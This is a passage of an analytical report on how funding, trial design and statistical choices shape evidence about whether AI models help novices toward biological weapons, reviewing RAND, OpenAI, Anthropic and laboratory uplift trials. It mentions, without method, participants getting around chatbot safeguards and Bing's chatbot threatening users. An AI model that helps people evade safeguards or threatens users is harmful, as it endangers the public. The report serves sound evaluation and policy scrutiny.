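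The developer also supplies the model. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the programs that screen out dangerous requests. Their results, like Gryphon's, are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get. A company can overstate the risk by describing what an unprotected model did as though any customer could repeat it, or understate it by reporting that the public model refused without mentioning how easily testers got around the refusal.

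Reassuring results also go out of date faster than frightening ones. If an old model could help someone make a weapon, a newer one without safeguards probably can too, but an old model's failure is much weaker evidence of what its successor can do. The participants in the trial finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models.

A study's result also depends on how well the participants use the model. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. A sponsor could get a more alarming result by recruiting people who are good at prompting, or a more reassuring one by recruiting beginners and giving them no training.

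### Designing the comparison

People in the internet-only group could read discussion forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked the AI summaries that search engines now display. Without that block, the two groups would have been more alike and the measured uplift probably smaller. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could go further and give the comparison group last year's model. The difference between the groups may then be slight even if AI as a whole has made attacks much easier. A developer that wanted an alarming result could give the comparison group fewer resources than a real attacker would have, for example by banning textbooks.

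A small study tends to be reassuring, because it may miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Fewer than 7% of either group did. They calculated that at such low rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. They reported this, but a sponsor could easily leave it out of a press release and announce that a randomised trial had found no danger.

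A study's conclusion can depend on how it measures success. In this trial, 5.2% of the people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. But when the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A company could truthfully quote the first result to reassure legislators or the second to alarm them. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the core tasks as their main measure before the trial began, so neither they nor their funders could choose the main measure after seeing the results.

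After the trial, the researchers lowered one threshold for success to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little material to reach the original. The people analysing the data didn't yet know who had used a model, so they couldn't tell which group the change would help. A sponsor that already knew the results could have argued for whichever threshold suited it.

A sponsor can also influence a study's conclusions through the choice of statistical standards. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a model gives no help with any of ten unrelated tasks, there is still about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that it will appear to help significantly with at least one, and a sponsor that wants the model to look dangerous can publicise that result. A common correction divides the cutoff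 by the number of tests, which here gives 0.5%. The stricter cutoff also makes real effects harder to detect, so a sponsor that wants the model to look safe can insist on it.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues found that research involving Meta applied a looser statistical standard to benefits than to harms. Meta's own researchers accepted a 10% significance cutoff when they measured Facebook's benefits to well-being, but a collaboration with academics on possible harms to the 2020 election used stricter corrections. In the election study, people who left the platform cast fewer votes for Donald Trump. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5% before correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers treated it as not significant.

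Hong and colleagues made choices that favoured finding uplift. They tested only whether models helped participants, not whether they hindered them, and did not correct for testing several tasks. They still found no significant difference on any single task among all participants, so these choices can't explain the reassuring result.

### Controlling the records and the announcement

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party evaluators usually work under confidential, ad hoc contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. Outsiders therefore seldom know who owns the transcripts or who may reanalyse them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that when evaluators work inside a developer, the developer can undermine their independence by controlling their notes or records.

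When a company holds the only copy of the data, outside researchers can struggle to detect errors in it. Academics in a programme called Social Science One waited almost two years for data from Facebook. They had already produced several papers when someone discovered that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues see no sign that Facebook left these users out deliberately, but the academics had no other data to check the dataset against. Researchers who study an AI model through a developer's logs would have the same problem.

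A sponsor that sees the data first can also drop frightening studies to reassure people, or dull ones to alarm them. It may not need to drop a study if it stops researchers from collecting the data. Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children using its virtual-reality headsets. They also accused Meta of deleting evidence of harm, and the company responded that any such deletions would have protected minors' privacy.

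In biology, sponsors have a respectable reason for secrecy. Casagrande described his 2023 statement as a summary of "what can be shared publicly", without saying who decided what could be shared. Hong and colleagues were more open about their advisory board, which assessed the risks of publishing their results and authorised publication. They named ten members, including one representative from each of two funders. Those two could not have outvoted the other eight, but a funder has more influence than its share of the votes if researchers hope for another grant.

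Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that tensions with developers over publishing findings are threatening the independence of the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September to admit. They add that developers sometimes demand results so quickly that evaluators can't reach confident conclusions. Kalkar and her colleagues belong to organisations that evaluate AI, and would benefit if legislators required more independent testing.

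Finally, the sponsor often tells legislators what the study found, as Amodei did in 2023. At a hearing, the sponsor can emphasise the model's worst answer or the number of mistakes it made, and the scientists who could correct the emphasis may not be there.

### Who pays for the studies and who may publish them

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls publication | What outsiders usually learn |
|---|---|---|---|
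| In-house test | The developer | The developer | What the developer puts in its system card |
| Paid contractor | The developer | Usually the developer, under a confidential contract | A summary, but rarely the fee or the terms |
| Industry association | Its member companies | Depends on the grant | The funders' names, if the researchers publish |
| Philanthropic grant | A foundation | Usually the researchers | Often the size and purpose of the grant |
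| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute, within any terms it accepted for access | Selected findings, without the most sensitive details |

In-house testers have the best access and the least independence. Paid contractors bring expertise that a developer may lack, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls them "second-party" evaluators, as distinct from third parties, which have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Gryphon was a small specialist firm when it tested Claude, and Deloitte, a large consultancy, bought its business in 2024. A firm of Deloitte's size can more easily withstand losing one client over an unwelcome finding, but it may also have other business with the same developer. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has since partnered with Accenture, another large consultancy, on a new evaluation practice.

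Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum funded Hong and colleagues' trial. The Forum is an association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Paying through an association keeps any one developer from being the only client, although all the members may want the same result. According to the paper, the researchers consulted their funders about parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The researchers also thank staff at six AI companies for help with design and operations.

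The paper declares no competing interests. Its acknowledgements disclose the funding and the companies' help, but a busy congressional aide might read only the declaration.

A foundation doesn't sell AI models, but it can choose researchers who share its worries, much as companies do in industrial selection. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested frontier models in pilot programmes. They don't need developers' money, but they have relied on developers' permission to see unreleased models, so they have some reason not to annoy those companies. Governments also have their own interests, such as helping domestic companies compete.

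Researchers who have no contract with a developer are free to publish but may have limited access to the models they want to study. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing access or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for this kind of work.

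### How much funding changes results

Medicine has the best evidence on the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored research to favour the sponsor's interests more often than independent research does. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and four co-authors, combined papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It covered 75 papers in all, but the main estimates used only some of them:

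- Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). If half of independent studies were favourable, about 64% of sponsored ones would be.
- They were 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers).
- They were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93 and the estimate used only four papers, so it shows very little.
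- Their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in independent studies (0.70 to 0.98, from six papers).

The reviewers rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality, on conclusions as low, and on harms as very low. The sponsored studies did as well as independent ones on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding. Lundh and his co-authors concluded that the usual checklists for bias can't detect whatever causes the difference in findings. A legislator's aide therefore can't rule out a funding effect by confirming that a study was randomised and blinded.

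The mismatch between results and conclusions matters most in hearings, because witnesses have time to give only the conclusions. A legislator who can read only one part of a sponsored study should probably read the results.

Companies may also influence results less when other funders share the cost. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. This comparison can't establish that outside funding caused the difference, since companies may pay alone for trials of the products they are most confident about.

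Technology research has weaker evidence on whether industry funding affects results, but good evidence on undisclosed ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) used public records to check 295 papers in leading journals for recent employment, funding or collaboration linking their authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified ties from the papers themselves in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' disclosure rules covered.

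Papers with industry ties had on average about twice the impact of other papers, measured by citations, news coverage and references in policy documents. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users, but the study couldn't show that funding caused it. Having a tie also doesn't mean a paper is biased, and the study defined ties so broadly that a grant from Google counted even if the paper was about Facebook.

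### Sponsors that publicise danger

A drug company profits if its drug works and has few side effects, so readers know which way a sponsored trial may lean. The direction is harder to tell with AI models. Like a drug trial, an uplift study measures how well a product performs a task, but nobody should be able to perform this task, so success counts as harm. The study will be too alarming if developers exaggerate what their products can do, and too reassuring if they play down side effects.

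A developer may want different results from its studies at different times. If a test shows that a finished model has crossed a capability threshold, the company may have to delay the launch and pay for stronger safeguards, so its managers have reason to hope for a low score. A study that the chief executive plans to describe to senators may be more useful to the company if its findings are frightening. Asking what depended on the result is therefore more informative than assuming that every company-funded study is biased in the same direction.

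Companies can also fund accurate research about one danger to draw attention away from another. Coca-Cola paid for work on inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Both links are real. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues call this "industrial distraction", and note that companies often use it to blame a product's users instead of its design. Studies of catastrophic misuse could be used this way because they focus on malicious users. But they also test what the product itself can do, and a company trying to blame its users would not want to publicise those results.

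Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't show which result its industry funder, the Frontier Model Forum, preferred. The trial found that AI models gave novices little help. If the Forum wanted alarming results, this finding would have been disappointing, and the researchers published it anyway. But the Forum's members also sell models, so the finding suits them. Settling the question would require a comparison like Lundh's between many company-funded risk studies and many independent ones, and there are not yet enough studies to make it. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on laboratory studies as rare, and as mostly very short or limited to ten or fewer participants.

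### Industry's hold over the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that companies produce and pay for so much AI research that legislators who wait for firm evidence will systematically neglect some dangers. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference. The paper also says that companies disclose selectively. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it.

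Some critics compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which emphasised scientific doubt to delay regulation. Their most pointed example is an article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy. Five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had for-profit affiliations that the article didn't disclose. A note added after publication says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but doesn't name them.

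Researchers with independent funding still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards. The industry's influence therefore looks weaker when measured by funding alone. The largest technology companies funded about 10% of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), and public and non-profit bodies were the main supporters of the field.

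Casper and colleagues mainly have in mind companies that deny danger. They conclude that the first AI rules should make companies produce and share evidence, so that legislators don't have to wait for companies to volunteer it. An opponent such as Yann LeCun could reply that lowering the standard of proof helps any company that wants to use a frightening but weak study to rush legislators. This is a good objection to restricting models on weak evidence, but a poor one to requiring disclosure, because disclosure would also expose a weak study.

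### Contractors who want more work

A contractor has two financial reasons to shade its findings, and they can conflict. A client that dislikes the results may not hire it again, which encourages it to report what the client wants to hear. It is also more likely to sell further tests if it finds a growing danger than if it finds none, which encourages it to overstate the risk. If the client also wants alarming findings, neither has a financial reason to resist them.

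By December 2023 Gryphon had this kind of continuing business. It was working with several developers on tests they could run repeatedly, and had run experiments and helped write biosecurity policies. Casagrande told the forum he was glad that leading companies had "engaged us to lend our expertise", and called for concerted action before models could truly aid an adversary. Such action would probably create more work for firms like his.

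But Casagrande volunteered that his work couldn't establish uplift, which a contractor interested only in profiting from alarm would have left out. He did suggest more experiments, which Gryphon was well placed to run, but they could also have shown that the danger was small.

### Shared funders

Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, funded much of the expertise available to Congress in 2023. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published that October, traced its grants. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity, and gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants.

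Open Philanthropy also paid for technology fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Several worked in Senate offices, including one in Senator Blumenthal's office who had come directly from OpenAI. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 for the first group, including grants to some of their host organisations.

The same people also had close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on the company's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario. In September 2023 RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. That month Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, warned a Senate panel about AI and biosecurity. He had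 earlier given about 40 congressional staff members a proposal for licensing AI developers and asked them to keep it off the public internet.

Critics objected to both the influence and its secrecy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the network would help established companies by promoting licences that few others could get. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later renewed the criticism of Horizon.

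Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it was "misguided" to think financial motives drove its funders or grantees, and that it also supported people who didn't share its concern about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon said it didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct them to particular offices, but according to a 2022 document that Politico found, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks. RAND said that its rules prevented funders from influencing its analysis, that its researcher's proposal wasn't final, and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee".

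These replies are fairly convincing on the charge of greed but less so on independence. Fortune (2023) summarised the story by saying that influence was exercised "covertly", which goes too far, since Horizon's website named its fellows and their placements. Still, a senator who heard similar warnings from Anthropic, Gryphon and RAND might have mistaken them for three independent judgements. Gryphon had worked for Anthropic and alongside RAND, and RAND and Anthropic had links to the same philanthropist.

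AI companies were also paying for congressional staff more directly. According to Politico, money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and IBM covered part of the salaries of AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Senate offices. A former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI proposed that programme and helped find its funding. Legislators accept such help because they lack technical staff. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that in an ideal world government offices would have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them.

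### What American witnesses must disclose

The House's "Truth in Testimony" rule requires witnesses from outside government to submit a curriculum vitae and a disclosure with their written testimony. Under the version adopted in 2021, they must list any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government money related to the hearing that they or the organisation they represent received in the previous 36 months. They must also say whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject.

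The rule doesn't cover grants and fees from private companies. A university biologist testifying about a study that an AI developer paid for would have to declare a related federal grant but not the developer's money, unless she also held a position with the company, such as adviser. A developer's chief executive would have to declare his position but not what his company had paid a contractor for the study he was describing.

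The Senate has no equivalent rule for all its committees, although each committee can ask its witnesses for more. Amodei testified to the Senate in 2023, and Alstott did so two months later. Casagrande's forum was not a committee hearing, so a Senate rule on testimony might not have applied to it.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act does little to fill this gap. Its definition of a lobbying contact excludes testimony to a congressional committee and material submitted for the public record of a hearing. It also excludes articles and speeches distributed to the public, which would cover most open letters. A private briefing meant to influence a bill usually counts if a registered lobbyist gives it. But the company's quarterly report would list only the issues, the chambers or agencies its lobbyists contacted, and an approximate total cost, not which legislators the lobbyists met or what they said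 about a study. Legislators will usually have to ask who paid for a study and whether the researchers were free to publish it.

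## How the warnings compare with later evidence

The Gryphon study behind Amodei's 2023 testimony had no comparison group. At least five later studies have compared people who had access to an AI model with people who had only the internet. In written and computer-based tasks, models gave no measurable advantage in 2023 and a large one by 2025. In laboratory work, the advantage was still small and uncertain in mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of newer models.

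### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams of three people act as attackers and plan a biological attack on paper. The main comparison covers 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had a chatbot, LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. RAND didn't name the actual chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

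Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, scored the plans for biological or operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure, viability, was the square root of the product of the two scores, so a plan with uneven scores rated lower than it would on a simple average. A plan with a 3 on both gets a 3, but a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2.

| Average score | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
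|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 (p = 0.87) | 2.96 (p = 0.25) |
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 (p = 0.68) | 3.13 (p = 0.22) |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 (p = 0.14) | 2.81 (p = 0.56) |

Each p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap from the internet-only teams at least as large as the one observed, and none was below the usual 5% cutoff. The experts also thought that none of the plans, made with or without a chatbot, was good enough to carry out an effective attack.

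Twelve teams were too few to reveal a small effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point in viability. The teams with chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on average, and confirming a gap that small would have required ten times as many teams.

Differences between people seem to have mattered more than the chatbots did. RAND added a team that was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams in the wider exercise. RAND put this down mainly to the team's careful reading of academic papers. (Only four experts scored that plan, and it skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.)

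The chatbots also had their ordinary safeguards. LLM A refused many questions, and its frustrated users went back to searching the internet. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about what a model without safeguards could have done, even in 2023.

According to its funding statement, RAND paid for the exercise with "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations", but it didn't name the supporters. Open Philanthropy had given RAND large grants for work on AI and biosecurity, though the statement doesn't show whether any of that money paid for this exercise. AI companies gave RAND secure access to the chatbots. Gryphon helped design the exercise and supplied 18 of the 45 team members and two of the eight judges.

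Walsh (2024) reports that when RAND announced the results, it concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by non-state groups. That conclusion goes further than the data allow, and a legislator who read only the announcement would have been too reassured. In the report, Mouton and colleagues wrote more carefully that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

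### What Casagrande had told the senators

The month before RAND published its results, Casagrande gave Senator Schumer's forum a preliminary account of the same exercise. He said that a model significantly improved the operational side of the plans but not the scientific side. RAND then reported no significant difference in the plans' viability. The two findings are compatible because viability combines the two sides, which Casagrande had reported separately.

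The published operational scores, the closest match to his claim, support it only in part. Teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and teams with LLM B scored slightly lower. For the two LLMs combined, the advantage was 0.31 points (p = 0.41). His preview was accurate on the scientific side.

Several innocent explanations are possible. Casagrande may have seen scores from before the judges met and revised them. He referred to "a frontier LLM", so he may have been describing only LLM A. The choice of statistical test also matters. Comparing each LLM A team with the internet-only team that had the same scenario, instead of comparing the two group averages, lowers the p-value from 0.14 to about 0.10, which is still not significant by the usual standard. Neither document explains the change.

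Testing two chatbots on two kinds of feasibility gave four comparisons, and a chatbot did better in one of them. If chatbots made no difference and the four comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). The forum heard about the advantage in operational feasibility before anyone outside the project could see the other three comparisons.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

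OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (31 January 2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. Everyone completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and Casagrande co-wrote the paper.

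GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. It raised their average completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the result was not conclusive.

The finding depended on a statistical choice, which OpenAI disclosed in a footnote. If the company had looked only at total accuracy, and so made no correction, it would have reported a significant difference.

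The larger gain for experts is hard to interpret, because they used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts may have gained more because of their expertise or because their model didn't refuse. The gains in completeness may also be smaller than they appear, because models write long answers, while people using the internet don't always record every detail they find.

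OpenAI argued that the usual significance tests are poorly suited to this subject because they mainly prevent false alarms, and missing a danger could do far more harm. That is a good reason to run a bigger trial after seeing a gain of 0.88 points, but not to tell legislators that the gain is real.

The company also found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips were "just a quick internet search away", and thought that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. Mouton and colleagues similarly found that the worrying answers in their chat logs mostly repeated what was already online. In 2023, Amodei told senators that the difficult steps required knowledge people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks. Both studies cast some doubt on that claim, but neither tested Gryphon's questions, so he may have been right about those particular steps.

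### The trial behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, which are stronger filters and security measures meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. One reason was a planning trial it had paid for. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contracted participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon's business the year before, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for any of the six other AI companies it compared.

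*Claude 4*, an online primer that summarises Anthropic's system card, gives average scores of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio is about 2.5, below the maximum of 2.8 that Anthropic had decided in advance it could accept without the stronger protections.

This is a much bigger effect than RAND or OpenAI had found. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called performance with Opus 4 "significantly greater" than with Google or earlier models. But the trial had too few people to show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. If both averages were off by 13 points, it could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12).

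Nobody can score above 100%, so if the internet group scores more than about 36%, no model can exceed the limiting ratio of 2.8, however dangerous it is. A developer could therefore make its model look safer by recruiting more capable participants for both groups.

Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, without claiming that the model had crossed its threshold. The company's policy required these protections unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. A legislator who hears that a company has activated stricter safeguards because of biological risk might easily take this as a finding that the model is dangerous.

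### Large gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the biggest measured effect so far. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of hard computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

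Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat those experts on three. The comparison may favor the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample was also small. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with science and programming backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each.

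The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Novices who overrule a correct model or ask it the wrong question get less accurate results than the model would alone. Studies of today's novices may therefore understate how much the same models could help people who use them better.

These models had some safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed. This figure is self-reported, and participants were answering test questions rather than planning an attack. Still, it suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 were not a reliable barrier.

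### Small gains in the laboratory

The same month, Hong and colleagues published a laboratory trial, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, that found much less uplift. Four of the 77 novices with access to models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

So few people finished that the result doesn't show whether models helped or hindered them. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

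After the trial, the researchers built a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. Using it, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. Under the model's assumptions, there was an 85.5% chance that AI helped at all, and a 95% chance that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. If 10% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 14% could do it with AI, with a range of about 7% to 26%.

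AI seems to have helped most with growing human cells. About 69% of the people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant.

When novices consulted the models about assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These novices sent in their first orders sooner than novices without the models, but were no more likely to order the right things. In December 2023, Casagrande had predicted that, unless somebody prevented it, the next year's models would make few enough errors to support a scientific project with many steps. Mid-2025 models still made too many, at least for novices who couldn't recognise the errors.

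Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI models became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without access became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading about it.

Before the trial, a separate survey asked biology experts and experienced forecasters to predict the results. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, which would mean AI more than doubled the success rate. Both predictions were far too high. Experts can therefore overestimate how quickly AI will help beginners in a laboratory, which is a reason to be cautious about the forecasts that legislators hear.

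The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, since the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials and split the work into separate tasks. But it may have understated the danger in other ways. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, because newer tools specialised for biology make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI.

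### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

Zhang's and Hong's participants used models from the same generation, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Hong and colleagues also thank three of Zhang's co-authors, all from SecureBio, for their help with the study. The difference between the two uplifts, about four times and about 1.4 times, therefore probably comes from the participants' tasks.

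A lack of hands-on skill may be the main obstacle, as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in 2023. In that case, a beginner could still contaminate her cells even if a model gave her everything in the textbooks. Alternatively, novices may not yet know how to get good help from a model. The difference matters for legislators because training people to use AI, or building software that guides them through a task, would remove the second obstacle much more easily than the first.

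The evidence doesn't settle whether practice would help novices get more from the models. In Zhang's study, the performance of models working alone suggests that novices fail to use much of what a model could offer. But in Hong's trial, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more practice with a chatbot may not be enough.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the idea that the need for hands-on skill protects us. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb. They also held conversations with three models from 2024, which they say gave accurate guidance on producing a dangerous virus. Brent and McKelvey concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

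Their conversations had the same weakness as Gryphon's red-teaming, because nobody compared the guidance with what a person could find without AI, or measured how many novices could follow it. Hong's trial does give their argument some unexpected support. More than half of the novices who had only the internet grew human cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Hands-on skill may therefore be a weaker barrier than many people assumed. But if novices can overcome it with YouTube, AI models add less to the risk.

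### What developers report about 2026 models

Developers have since begun testing for greater dangers. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology uplift trial, expert red-teaming and joint testing with a US government centre, all under the heading ASL-4. In 2025, TIME described ASL-4 as the level for models that could pose major national security risks. Running these tests does not necessarily mean that a company has found a danger at that level.

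Hong and colleagues cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, among documents that report strong performance on tests of knowledge. They argue that such scores may overestimate how much a model helps someone in a laboratory. The best evidence for this is their own trial, which used models chosen because they had also scored well on biology tests.

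The warning applies to those 2026 models too, but nobody knows to what extent. More accurate models could help a great deal if Hong's novices failed mainly because the models gave them wrong DNA sequences, but will help little if the cause was clumsy technique. Only another trial with people in a laboratory can show which it was, and OpenAI found that even a trial with written tasks was expensive because of the security it required and the number of participants it had to pay.

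### Scoring the 2023 forecast

Amodei forecast in 2023 that, at some point between July 2025 and July 2026, AI might fill in all the missing pieces of knowledge and might then enable many more people to carry out a large-scale attack. Whether he was right depends on which of these two claims is assessed.

Amodei's forecast of what models would know has been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that on most public multiple-choice tests of biology, models had gone from mostly below human experts in early 2023 to clearly above them. On a test of practical virology problems, according to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. In 2023, Amodei had said models could supply this type of knowledge only "incompletely and unreliably". But his phrase "all the missing pieces"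 still overstated what models could provide in mid-2025, when they were giving Hong's novices the wrong DNA sequences.

His forecast that AI would enable many more people to act is unproven. The trials on paper point towards it, since RAND's exercise found no measurable effect and Anthropic's later trial found a ratio of about 2.5 with Claude Opus 4. RAND and Anthropic used different tasks and scoring, so these numbers can't show how fast the effect grew. The laboratory trial found at most a modest gain. It ended on 22 August 2025, barely a month into the forecast period, and no comparable test covers the other eleven months. Participants got GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before.

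A fair test would give people with an ordinary science education a model from July 2026 without its safeguards, and compare their success at a harmless version of the whole process with that of a similar group using only the internet. If several times as many people succeeded with the model, Amodei's forecast would look right about the danger, even if no attack had ever occurred. If the model made little difference, he would have been wrong at least about the date.

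Nobody has publicly reported a large-scale biological attack carried out with AI's help. This is poor evidence about Amodei's forecast, because he spoke of a risk and such attacks are very rare anyway. A database that Mouton and colleagues cite lists 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, most of which killed no one. At that rate, the chance of a year without an attack is about 49%, and it would still be about 24% if AI had doubled the rate. A year without an attack should therefore shift our opinion only slightly, and even less for attacks big enough to cause mass casualties.

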